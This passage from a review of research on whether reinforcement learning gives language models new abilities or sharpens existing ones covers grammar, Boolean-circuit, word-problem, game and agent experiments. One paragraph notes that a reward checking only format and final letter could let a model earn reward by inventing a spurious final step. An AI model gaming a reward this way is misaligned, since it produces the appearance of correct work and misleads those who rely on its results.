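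The balance of easy and hard problems may matter as well. RFT keeps every correct answer, so easy problems supply most of its training data. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared the two methods on counting problems and found that only 595 of the 7,961 answers RFT kept came from hard problems. GRPO's updates give more weight to harder problems. In the grammar, the hard problems require merged steps, so RFT may have levelled off partly because it trained on too few of them. Training GRPO with the failures removed, or RFT with equal numbers of answers from easy and hard problems, would help separate these explanations.

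GRPO can also outperform RFT without teaching the model new skills. Chaudhry found that GRPO was 8 to 11 percentage points more accurate than RFT, but with 64 attempts the base model solved 98% of the problems and the GRPO models about 96%. Three rounds of RFT with fresh samples recovered only 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap. Stale samples can't explain the difference in the grammar experiment, because both methods sampled from the current model throughout.

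Comparing successful rollouts with failed ones works poorly when hardly any succeed. In the grid experiment from *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, fewer than 2% of rollouts on two-level tasks succeeded, even after fine-tuning on composed examples. GRPO then raised the log-probability of incorrect programs about three times as much as that of correct ones.

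GRPO also favours valid steps only if they lead to more reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that GRPO makes valid reasoning more likely on average if valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does. The proof assumes that groups are large enough to give stable averages.

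The grammar's reward doesn't guarantee this condition, because it checks the format and the final letter but not whether each step is legal. A model could get the reward by inventing a last step that ends in the right letter. If the model had found this trick early, GRPO would probably have reinforced it. Spurious steps stayed rare in these runs, but a different starting model might have learned to produce them.

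### Chains in the pretraining data

Whether merged steps emerged depended on how the pretraining data arranged contractions. The researchers controlled this by giving contractions extra weight when they generated the random chains. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, for example, the chance of choosing the contraction is 25% with equal weights and 57% with a contraction weight of 4, which the main experiment used.

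Models pretrained with a low weight never reliably learned to merge steps. With higher weights, merging started earlier and became more common. But a higher weight makes contractions both more frequent overall and more likely to follow one another.

To separate these effects, Abdulsalam and colleagues made a dataset with about the same share of contractions as a weight of 2 produces, but with fewer of them in a row. A model pretrained on it behaved much like one trained with a weight of 1. The model therefore needed practice at doing several contractions in a row, not just exposure to more of them.

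The researchers conclude that pretraining supplies short procedures, which reinforcement learning then compresses. A simpler possibility is that the chains also helped because a model that tends to keep contracting should reach the target letter more often, which gives GRPO more successes to learn from. Comparing models with the same initial success rate but different amounts of chaining would show whether the chains matter for any other reason.

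### Boolean circuits and Qwen3-4B

A grammar macro always involves the same letters, so the small model could have memorised its macros one by one. To test for a more general skill, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, which combine true and false values using operations called gates.

For example, an XOR gate, written ⊕, outputs true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. One circuit has two gates:

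- g₁ = B ⊕ B
- g₂ = A ⊕ g₁

B always equals itself, so g₁ is false. XORing A with false leaves A unchanged, so g₂ = A. A step-by-step solution includes both results, while a macro rewrites A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) directly as A.

Qwen probably knew some Boolean algebra already, so the researchers replaced the names of the gates with meaningless tokens. They taught the model what the tokens meant by fine-tuning it on solutions that removed one gate at a time. These solutions contained none of the macros the researchers later analysed. They then trained the model with GRPO, using a limit of 128 tokens and rewarding only the final answer.

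The fine-tuned starting model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fit within the limit. On longer ones, it rarely succeeded even with 1,024 attempts. The model trained with GRPO had 16 attempts at each:

| Lines the solution must save | Solved after GRPO |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27 of 40 |
| 2 | 20 of 40 |
| 3 | 6 of 40 |
| 4 | 4 of 40 |

Each of these 57 solutions used at least one valid macro. A program checked every intermediate result, and no solution relied on an invalid step. The learned shortcuts were reliable enough to save a line or two, but the model still failed most circuits that required more compression.

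The researchers also checked whether the model could apply each type of simplification with new variable names. In the table, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not", while X and Y can stand for any part of a circuit:

| Simplification | Required during GRPO | Correct uses, out of circuits where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
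| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The first two results rule out memorised strings, because the variable names changed from problem to problem. The third shows transfer to a simplification that neither fine-tuning nor GRPO had required, although nine circuits are a small test. That simplification is also closely related to the first two, since all three remove a part that is always true or always false.

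The last simplification, called absorption, is a standard law of Boolean algebra, but the model never used it. This suggests that GRPO didn't simply reconnect the meaningless tokens to everything Qwen had learned about the subject, and that the model learned one family of shortcuts rather than a general ability to merge steps.

### A new solution or a shorter one?

In both experiments, the hard problems are hard mainly because of the token limit. They use the same rules as the easy ones, and a model with more tokens could solve them one step at a time. Abdulsalam and colleagues do not report how the starting models perform with a higher limit. The fine-tuned Qwen would probably do well, since it solved nearly every circuit that fit within the limit and the longest ones need only four more lines. The small grammar model might still struggle, because it often failed even when it had enough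 tokens.

In another experiment, raising the token limit reversed the result of such a comparison. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on mathematics problems, allowing about 4,000 tokens per answer. On AIME problems with the same limit, the trained model scored 34.8 percentage points higher than its starting model. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, it scored 30.2 points lower. At that higher limit, the starting model averaged about 27,000 tokens per answer, while the trained model still averaged about 5,000.

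Writing less can still require a change in what a model computes. When Zavidnyi and colleagues interrupted the starting model near 4,000 tokens and made it answer, its score rose by only 8.9 points, so learning to stop in time explains only part of the gain from training. Similarly, a model that goes directly from qiq to a has to account for the missing qs without writing it down. The starting model could almost never do this reliably enough to solve the longer problems, so merging steps is arguably a new skill, though it saves space rather than revealing a new method.

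Models can also learn this skill without reinforcement learning. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on full solutions to algebra problems written in unfamiliar symbols, then asked it to use one step fewer. Only 8% of these shorter answers were correct. That rose to more than 90% after several rounds of fine-tuning on the model's own correct short answers. This method resembles the RFT that levelled off in the grammar, but the researchers explicitly asked for shorter answers and kept the full solutions in the training data.

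Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to split merged steps. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 3-billion-parameter models on arithmetic solutions that always performed two operations at a time. The models could solve longer problems with an even number of operations, but did little better than chance when the number was odd, because one operation was left over. After GRPO on problems with 9 to 15 operations, the models learned to do single operations and could solve many odd-length problems with 25 or more operations. This gain can't come from fitting solutions into less space, since the test left ample room. But both models could surely do single additions before fine-tuning, so GRPO may have restored an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed.

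## How much the pretraining data must already contain

In the grammar study, models learned to merge steps only if their pretraining data contained several contractions in a row. Other researchers have measured more directly how much of a skill a model needs before reinforcement learning can build on it. They also trained small models from scratch, so they knew what the pretraining data contained and could vary it.

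### Problems just beyond the familiar length

In December 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue did this with word problems, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. Their program generates a network of quantities linked by arithmetic, then turns it into a story about a zoo, a school or a film festival. For example, if a zoo has 3 lions and 2 more elephants than lions, how many animals does it have in total? The answer takes two operations: 3 + 2 = 5 elephants, then 3 + 5 = 8 animals.

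The researchers pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of these problems and their worked solutions, all with 2 to 10 operations. With 128 attempts per problem, the model could solve nearly all problems with 2 to 10 operations, some with 11 to 14 and almost none with 15 to 20. They then trained the model with GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

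On problems of familiar length, every version raised pass@1, but none raised pass@128, which was already close to 100% and could hardly rise. The same explanation doesn't fit Yue and colleagues' results, because their base model still had room to improve.

On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 percentage points. Training on problems with 11–14 operations also improved results on those with 15–20, which neither pretraining nor GRPO had covered. Training on 7–10 or 17–20 operations produced smaller gains, and the reward soon levelled off for both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training problems should be at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

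The gain on 15–20 operations is more interesting because the starting model could almost never solve those problems. Its accuracy fell more sharply than independent errors at each step would explain. If errors were independent, a model that solves 10-operation problems only 3% of the time would solve 20-operation problems about 0.09% of the time, and so about 11% of them within 128 attempts. The unfamiliar length seems to have caused extra errors, which practice on slightly longer problems partly reduced. The model learned to apply a familiar procedure for more steps, using the same four operations.

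Some of this benefit could come from seeing longer problems. To test this, the researchers compared reinforcement learning (GRPO) with further training on worked solutions, mostly to 11–14-operation problems, using equal amounts of computation. Worked solutions followed by a little GRPO gave the best single-attempt accuracy on 11–14 operations. Spending most of the computation on GRPO worked better on 15–20 operations, which the worked solutions didn't cover.

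### Checking every step

A model given 128 attempts may reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues checked the steps as well as the answer. Pretraining had taught the model to write each solution as a series of definitions, such as "Define elephants as E; so E = 3 + 2 = 5". For each definition, a program identified the earlier quantities used, calculated the value, and compared both with the network behind the problem.

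An attempt counts as correct only if every required step and the final answer match, though extra steps are allowed. This makes the pass@128 gains much harder to dismiss as lucky guesses than gains on AIME or leg counting. But the check can be too strict, because it rejects valid solutions that merge two steps, as the grammar model learned to do.

### One per cent of a new setting

Another experiment tested whether a model could apply the long chains of operations it had learned from zoo problems to school problems. The pretraining data included zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, but only two-operation school problems, and the researchers varied how much of the data came from the school setting. They then trained the models with GRPO on equal numbers of zoo and school problems of all lengths.

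| School problems in pretraining | Result on school problems after GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | Transfer failed |
| 0.1% | Transfer failed |
| 1% | Transfer succeeded, even with 20 operations |
| 10% | Transfer succeeded |

The exposure could be very simple, since the models had seen no school problems with more than two operations before GRPO. But the 1% figure, which corresponds to 100 million tokens, is specific to this design, and the researchers tested nothing between that and 10 million. In a separate experiment where the school problems covered all lengths, 0.1% was enough for pass@k on school problems to rise substantially, even when GRPO used only zoo problems.

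The models without any exposure may also have failed largely because of unfamiliar vocabulary rather than poor reasoning. They learned language only from the generated problems, so a model that had never read about schools might not have known how to use school-related words. A model pretrained on web text would not have this difficulty with a new story.

### The key and the hammer

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues built a key-and-chest game that let them control how often pretraining showed a correct but unusual decision, switching from the key to a hammer. Normally, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. In 5% of games, the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed key gives the same message in both kinds of game.

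After k failures, the probability that the lock has changed is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

The probability π is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. If the player has one try left, the hammer succeeds with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π), so the hammer is the better choice once π passes 44%, which happens after the second failure.

Small models were pretrained on 9 million games by a scripted player that switched tools with probability π. The models learned to switch too, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. GRPO changed these figures to 10% and 77%, so the models chose the better tool more often in both cases, even though the key earns most of the rewards overall.

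The result changed when the researchers made early switching rare in the data by adding games from a player that kept using the key until it had failed four times. When one in 23 decisions after two failures was a switch, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch. When the share was one in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs did. In these 90 runs, GRPO cut the already small probability of the correct choice by between a quarter and a half. The model kept earning rewards with the key and hardly ever tried the hammer when it would have worked.

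The sharpening view therefore overstates the benefit of reinforcement learning in one respect, because training can suppress a correct behaviour that the starting model already produces instead of amplifying it. Something similar might partly explain why the ProRL model did worse than its starting model on some questions.

### Why similar runs ended differently

Each of the game's nine rules has its own obstacle and usual tool, yet most runs learned to switch either for all nine rules or for none. Of 210 runs with different levels of rarity and group sizes, 53 learned to switch for all nine, 138 for none, and 19 for only some.

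A likely reason is that the same habit works for all the rules, which is to try the other tool when the usual one fails. A success on any rule strengthens this habit, which leads to more switching and more successes. A run with a few early successes can therefore improve rapidly, while a similar run without them keeps reinforcing use of the usual tool. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues haven't examined the models' internal activity to confirm this. The ten runs at each setting also began from different pretrained models, so luck during GRPO may not be the only cause of the differences between runs.

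In one run, the model never tried switching on one of the rules during GRPO, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Its successes on the other rules must have caused the rise. A model can therefore learn from related problems even if it never succeeds on the kind of problem in question. The general habit had appeared in the pretraining data, though, so GRPO spread a rare behaviour rather than creating a new one.

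As mentioned earlier, a run had even odds of take-off if about 35 of its groups could be expected to contain a successful switch. If the chance of success on problem i is q_i for each attempt and a group has N attempts, the expected number of such groups is

$$D = \sum_i \left[1-(1-q_i)^N\right]$$

where a repeated problem counts again each time it appears.

The formula shows why larger groups can hurt when the total number of attempts is fixed. Suppose each of 640 attempts has a 5% chance of success. Dividing them into groups of four would give about 30 groups with at least one success, while groups of 64 would give only about 10. In the experiment with the most frequent switching, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, compared with 3 of 10 with groups of 64. *BroRL* found that larger groups helped, but it also increased the total number of attempts per step.

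Repeating problems made take-off much more likely. With groups of 256, training once on 400 problems led to take-off in 1 of 10 runs, and training on them eight times led to take-off in all 10. Restarting from the pretrained model was counterproductive because it lost any progress towards the first successes.

### A theorem about simple examples

The key-and-hammer models failed when useful successes were too rare. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can also fail when it gets half its answers right.

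The task gives the model two separate chains of n points, with the links in any order, and a starting point on one of them. The model must name the last point on that chain. It can write down other points along the way, but the reward depends only on which chain's end it reaches. The efficient method is to follow the links forward. A model could also earn a high reward by wandering back and forth along the correct chain, so the reward alone doesn't require an efficient method.

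Simple examples start within a fixed distance of the end. Let c be the share of simple examples in the training data and ε the largest acceptable chance of a wrong step. The first theorem states that the model learns to step forward with probability at least 1 − ε within a training time of order

$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}$$

This holds from any starting point, even one that needs more steps than any training example. The second theorem shows that if every training example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

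Suppose the model has a 20% chance of jumping to the other chain at each step. If it starts three steps from the end, it has a 51% chance of reaching the end without jumping. If it starts 20 steps away, that chance is about 1%. It is then almost equally likely to finish on either chain, so it still succeeds about half the time, but a small improvement in one step hardly affects the reward. Its successes are therefore almost no help in identifying which steps were good. Barzilai and colleagues' task-advantage ratio describes the same problem, and here it is very close to 1.

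The proof assumes a model with a single simplified attention layer, trained with the exact average gradient instead of one estimated from a limited sample of answers. It also assumes that the model starts with a slight preference for stepping forward over stepping back, so the theorem shows how reinforcement learning can turn a weak tendency into a reliable procedure, but not where the tendency comes from. The first theorem also requires all the other training examples to be hard. The researchers think this condition is unnecessary, and their experiments also worked with intermediate examples.

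### Testing the theorem on language models

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the prediction on two 3-billion-parameter models with shuffled equations such as x₇ = x₁₅ + 1, in which every variable is 0 or 1. The hardest problems require the model to follow a path of 14 dependencies. They also repeated Zhang and colleagues' pretraining and tested that model on 20-operation word problems:

| Model | Trained on hardest problems only | Trained on a mixture including the hardest | Trained on a mixture without the hardest |
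|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 52.9% | 96.2% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50.2% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| 100-million-parameter model | 43.2% | 84.8% | 78.7% |

All the scores are for the hardest problems. The first two rows show accuracy with one answer per problem. Guessing would give 50%, so training only on hard problems taught those models practically nothing. The last row shows pass@128, judged only by the final answer, which is a looser standard than Zhang and colleagues used, so some of those successes may be lucky.

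Mixing difficulty levels helps only if the easier problems lead towards the harder ones, so greater variety in the training data doesn't explain the benefit. Qwen reached 96.8% after training on difficulty levels 5, 10 and 15, but only 52.9% after training on levels 13, 14 and 15. Training only on very simple problems also failed. These results fit Zhang and colleagues' edge of competence and Huang and colleagues' theory that progress passes from one difficulty level to the next.

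The researchers also examined 100 correct solutions to problems with a single chain of dependencies. GPT-5.1, another language model, classified 98 of them as tracing the chain back from the target and then calculating forward. This supports the claim that the model learned an efficient procedure, but it doesn't show that the procedure was new. Both 3-billion-parameter models could probably solve short systems of equations before training. Sampling the starting models many times on the hardest problems wouldn't show whether they already had the procedure, because at least one of two random guesses is correct 75% of the time. Checking each step, as Zhang and colleagues did, would be more informative.

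### Which results might apply to larger models

Models pretrained on ordinary text also need to solve some problems before reinforcement learning can improve them. *Primitives and Paths* fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to perform two operations on strings of digits. All three mastered the separate operations, but they solved none of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. After GRPO, two models still had zero accuracy on combined problems, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached 48%. Before GRPO, Gemma-3-1B had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems in at least some attempts, which was apparently enough. After fine-tuning on just 100 combined examples, the other two models could solve some combined problems, and GRPO then improved them as well.

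In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time before training and almost always afterwards. The larger Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples and didn't learn to. A larger model therefore still needs an initial success to learn from.

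Partial credit can help a model learn a hard problem, as it did in Manufactoria. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one AIME problem that it initially solved 3.9% of the time. A binary reward raised its success rate to 10.2%, while credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. The researchers argue that this overturns the sharpening view, but the model could already sometimes solve the problem before training. The partial credit also came from a known solution, so it gave the model much more information than whether its answer was right. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model to avoid the correct answer, its success rate stayed at zero even with partial credit.

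The exact thresholds probably won't carry over to larger models. The 1% figure comes from a model that had read only generated word problems. The count of 35 successful groups comes from one game, and changes to the training method raised it up to threefold. The count did not depend noticeably on model size, but the largest model had only 85 million parameters. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues judged OLMo-3-7B, an openly released language model, too unreliable to test the count with reinforcement learning. Its final version won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly because it gave invalid commands.

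## Tool-using agents over several turns

Most of the experiments so far test a model that writes one answer using only the prompt. An agent works over several turns, and in each one it takes an action, such as searching documents or running a program, reads the result and decides what to do next.

Several turns might matter because later steps can depend on information that the model didn't have at the start. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent can search for the film, learn the director's name and then search for that name. An agent that can search only once has to know or guess the name. More independent attempts don't solve this, because one attempt can't use what another found. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that reinforcement learning widens what a model can do on tasks like this, even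 if it doesn't for single answers in mathematics.

### Counting attempts and turns

Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each attempt may take up to T turns. In their experiment, a turn is one search and its result, so with T = 0 the agent can't search. The researchers estimate PASS@(k,T) with the usual pass@k formula, applied separately for each T.

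Suppose that a test has one question that takes a single search and one that takes two. Before training, the agent answers the easy question 20% of the time and never answers the hard one. One kind of training makes it more reliable, raising its success rate on the easy question to 60%. Another widens its reach, raising its success rate on the hard question to 5%:

| | 1 attempt, 2 turns | 64 attempts, 2 turns | 64 attempts, 1 turn |
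|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| More reliable | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Wider reach | 12.5% | 98% | 50% |

With 64 attempts, the benefit of solving tasks more reliably disappears, while the benefit of solving a wider range of tasks becomes obvious if the agent can search twice. Like ordinary pass@k, though, the measure can't distinguish tasks an agent never solves from tasks it solves very rarely.

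### A lead that grows with more attempts

Zhai and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they call the base model although it is instruction-tuned. They used Wikipedia-based questions from HotPotQA. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the evidence, and a keyword search returns the best match. "Comparison" questions need two separate facts, while "bridge" questions need a chain of two searches, as in the film example. Mathematics problems without a search tool served as a control.

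The researchers trained the model with GRPO on 200 questions, half of each type, for 1,000 steps. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference, apart from small differences such as capital letters, and 0 otherwise. They also fine-tuned a copy of the starting model on one correct worked example for each of the same 200 questions. The test had 100 problems of each kind, with 64 attempts at each and up to five searches per attempt:

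| | Mathematics, 1 attempt | 64 attempts | Comparison, 1 attempt | 64 attempts | Bridge, 1 attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.5% | 84% | 18.6% | 82% | 36.3% | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.3% | 84% | 27.8% | 86% | 33.5% | 81% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 42.7% | 89% | 39.8% | 85% | 27.4% | 73% |

On bridge questions, the model trained with reinforcement learning did slightly worse than its starting model with one attempt, matched it with about four, and led by 4 percentage points with 64. Pure sharpening should instead produce a large early lead that eventually disappears. The lead did shrink on comparison questions, from 9 points to 4. There was no net change on mathematics questions. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands an agent's abilities on tasks that require chained searches.

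### The lead doesn't depend on chaining

If the trained model had learned to chain searches, its lead on bridge questions should be small when it can search only once. The full results allow a check. This table shows its lead over the starting model in percentage points:

| Searches allowed | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.6 | +2.1 | +4.1 | +6.0 |
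| 1 | −3.5 | 0.0 | +1.7 | +4.0 |
| 2 | −1.4 | +3.4 | +3.2 | +4.0 |
| 3 | −2.9 | +2.9 | +3.5 | +2.0 |
| 5 | −2.8 | +0.6 | +1.5 | +4.0 |

With 64 attempts, the lead is as large with one search as with five, and it is larger with no searches. These are net figures, so the lead could come from different questions in each row, but nothing in them suggests that taking several turns caused it. With three searches, the lead also narrows after 16 attempts instead of widening.

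Many bridge questions can be answered without chaining searches, although they are designed to require it. The starting model answered 67% of them correctly at least once in 64 attempts when limited to one search, and 77% when it could search five times. There are only ten paragraphs to search, so one query can retrieve the paragraph with the answer, and the model may know or guess the missing name.

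The trained model's lead without search suggests that it also learned something about giving answers. With 64 attempts per question and no searching, the starting model answered only 6% of comparison questions correctly, while the trained model answered 24% and the fine-tuned model 67%. Many of these questions have only two plausible answers, so a model that gives a short answer each time should eventually get most of them right. The starting model probably often asked to search anyway or gave an answer that didn't match the required wording.

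The starting model knew how to use the tool. The prompt explained the format, and the starting model answered more bridge questions correctly on the first attempt than the trained model. But it was poor at deciding when to stop. On comparison questions, its single-attempt accuracy fell from 31.6% with two searches allowed to 18.6% with five, even though it didn't have to use the extra searches. Some of the trained model's lead on these questions may therefore come from learning when to stop.

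Formatting is less likely to explain why only the trained model answered some bridge questions. Zhai and colleagues read the attempts and found that the starting model usually made a sensible first search, then repeated it in other words, searched too narrowly or picked out the wrong name. The trained model copied the right name into its next search.

### Six questions changed hands

The 4-point lead on bridge questions comes from five questions that only the trained model answered and one that only the starting model answered. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly 22% of the time.

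The fine-tuned model's mathematics result suggests how much scores can change by chance. Although its training included no mathematics, it answered every problem the starting model did and five more. That result is more one-sided than the one on bridge questions, which also depended on when training stopped. The trained model answered 78 bridge questions after 850 steps, only one more than the starting model, and 81 after 1,000 steps.

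Zhai and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly simulating new attempts from each model's observed success rates. The simulations averaged 5.0 questions gained (95% range 2 to 8) and 2.7 lost (1 to 5). The researchers argue that the result isn't noise because both ranges stay above zero. But sampling the same model twice would also produce some gains and losses, so the relevant figure is the average net gain of 2.3 questions.

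Sixty-four attempts are also too few to show that the starting model couldn't answer the five questions, since a model with a 1% success rate on a question would fail all 64 about half the time. Sampling those five questions thousands of times would take little compute and be much more informative. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gains to the "reweighting" of strategies that the starting model already used, which is close to the sharpening view.

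### Fine-tuning on the same questions

The contrast with fine-tuning is statistically stronger. The model trained with reinforcement learning answered nine bridge questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and the fine-tuned model answered one that the other missed. A split this uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Zhai and colleagues say the comparison isolates the effect of a model's own exploration, because both models trained on the same 200 questions.

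However, reinforcement learning used 16,000 attempts and took about 55 hours, while fine-tuning used 200 examples and took 12 minutes. The examples also followed a fixed template in which the searches were the exact titles of the two correct paragraphs, and the model can't always infer those titles from the question. After fine-tuning, the model tried only about 15 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts at a bridge question, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning. Imitating a narrow template seems to have reduced the variety of its searches, which helps over many attempts. Rejection fine-tuning on the model's own successful searches would be a fairer comparison.

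### A larger test in November 2026

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested the idea on more varied tasks, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees which tests fail and revises it. The other tasks involve calling software functions (BFCL), querying databases (InterCode-SQL) and using a command line (Terminal-Bench).

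With GRPO and two other algorithms, the trained agents stayed ahead of their starting models at every number of attempts tested, up to 128. This result supports Zhai and colleagues' conclusion much more broadly than six bridge questions do, although 128 attempts still can't rule out rare successes by the starting models.

Unlike in the HotPotQA experiment, the lead depended on having enough turns. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded at least once in eight attempts, before and after GRPO:

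| Task | Full number of turns | A quarter of the turns: before → after | All turns: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 | 34.0% → 31.9% | 58.5% → 78.0% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 10 | 42.8% → 31.5% | 56.8% → 66.5% |
| BFCL | 24 | 4.8% → 3.8% | 37.8% → 45.0% |
| InterCode-SQL | 10 | 29.8% → 27.0% | 40.8% → 49.4% |

The short limit makes some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks impossible, but an agent can in principle solve the programming and database tasks with its first submission. On those tasks, the trained agent did worse than its starting model when it had few chances to revise.

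To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put both 4-billion-parameter agents in the same situations and compared their next actions. The trained agent chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations in DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% in FrozenLake. After the researchers introduced a mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Starting from a broken program, the trained agent eventually succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for its starting model. In BFCL, it corrected 41.4% of failed function calls on the next turn, compared with 27.2% for its starting model.

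Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have taught the agents to recover from mistakes rather than to make fewer of them. A single-answer test would not measure this ability, because it gives the model no results to react to. But the starting models could already recover fairly often, so this looks more like strengthening an existing skill than creating a new one, as with the tool-switching in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' game.

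A change in training can prevent the poor results with few turns. Zhu and colleagues also trained agents with a turn limit that varied at random from 10% to 100% of the usual number. This raised the 8-billion-parameter agent's score on DeepCoder-MT with a quarter of the turns from 31.5% to 45.5%, slightly above its starting model's. Its score with all ten turns did not fall.

### Mixed results from practical agents

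Developers of practical agents usually report far fewer attempts. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, and *SWE-Master* (2026) cover agents that fix real software bugs, while *SETA* (2026) covers command-line tasks. Each row compares an agent before and after reinforcement learning:

| | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mohsin and colleagues | 35.2% → 43.0% | 51.1% → 60.7% (eight) |
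| *SETA* | 40% → 43% | 54% → 58% (five) |
| *SWE-Master* | 57.8% → 61.4% | 70.2% → 70.8% (eight) |

The lead grew slightly in Mohsin and colleagues' experiment and almost vanished in *SWE-Master*. The rewards might explain the difference. *SWE-Master* rewarded only working fixes, while Mohsin and colleagues also gave credit for trying different parts of the code and for writing tests that catch wrong fixes. But the figures aren't fully comparable, because in *SWE-Master* another model picked one of the eight fixes, and its mistakes could hide a difference between the agents. The *SETA* gains are small, and the trained agent's single-attempt score has an uncertainty of 2.5 points.

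*KARL* (2026), which trains a search agent from the model GLM 4.5 Air, makes a stronger claim. On one set of research questions, the trained agent's best of two attempts scored higher than the starting model's best of 16. On another set, the trained agent could at least occasionally solve 37.2% of the training questions that the starting model had failed 16 times, even though these questions were left out of training. The researchers call this direct evidence of new abilities. However, a model that answers a question correctly 3% of the time has a 61% chance of failing 16 attempts and a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 16, so the second result could arise without any improvement. Giving the starting model another 16 attempts at the same questions would show how much of the 37.2% is due to luck.

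Experiments on mathematics with tools also disagree. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) reports that average accuracy and pass@k rose together by more than 10% on AIME. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning raised accuracy on Countdown from 35.8% to 56.6% with one attempt, but its advantage over fine-tuning shrank as the number of attempts increased.

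Comparing a trained model with its starting model is fair only if both have the tool, because a tool alone can increase the range of problems a model can solve. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), a model with a tool solved 82.0% of 512 olympiad problems within 256 attempts, compared with 68.4% for a text-only model.

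## Comparing solutions and internal activity before and after training

A model's success rate can rise after training either because it solves problems in a new way or because it uses an old way more often. In an artificial task like the rewriting system, a program can check every step to determine which happened. This is rarely possible for ordinary problems in mathematics, physics and coding, so researchers compare the model's solutions, the individual tokens in them and the activity inside the network before and after training.

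### Physics problems that only one model solves

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models, including the second version of ProRL, with their starting models. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and all the starting models could already reason at length. Each model made eight attempts at each of 300 physics problems.

In the 18 pairs with up to 7 billion parameters, the starting models solved 85% of the problems that the trained models solved, and the trained models solved 83% of the problems that the starting models solved. In 392 cases only the trained model succeeded, and in 457 only the starting model did.

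In about two thirds of the 392 cases, the starting model had run out of tokens in at least one attempt. In the other 128, it had finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. Eight failures rule out only success rates above about 31%, at 95% confidence, so Yang gave four of the starting models 56 more attempts at 121 such cases:

- In 87 cases, the starting model solved the problem.
- In 22, the trained model's advantage disappeared when both models tried again.
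- In 9, the answers differed only in form, as when a model writes 0.000225 g instead of 0.225 mg.
- In 3, the trained model got some physics right that the starting model got wrong.

A check of 23 other cases, without extra attempts, found two more real differences, bringing the total to 5 out of 144. Two of the five came from ProRL.

A model that fails all 64 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of up to 4.6%, so testing with few attempts is better for disproving a claim of a new ability than for confirming one.

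This was also a weak test of what training can add. Physics made up at most about 1% of the training data for nearly all the models whose developers describe the mix, and Yang had kept only problems that another language model could sometimes solve. On 671 physics problems without that filter, most of them harder, the trained models kept an advantage even with more sampling. In 162 cases, the trained model repeated its success in 24 further attempts while the starting model still failed. The reverse happened in 70. The difference of about five problems per pair of models is small but hard to dismiss as luck. Competition mathematics, which all the models had trained on, showed a similar imbalance of 44 to 17.

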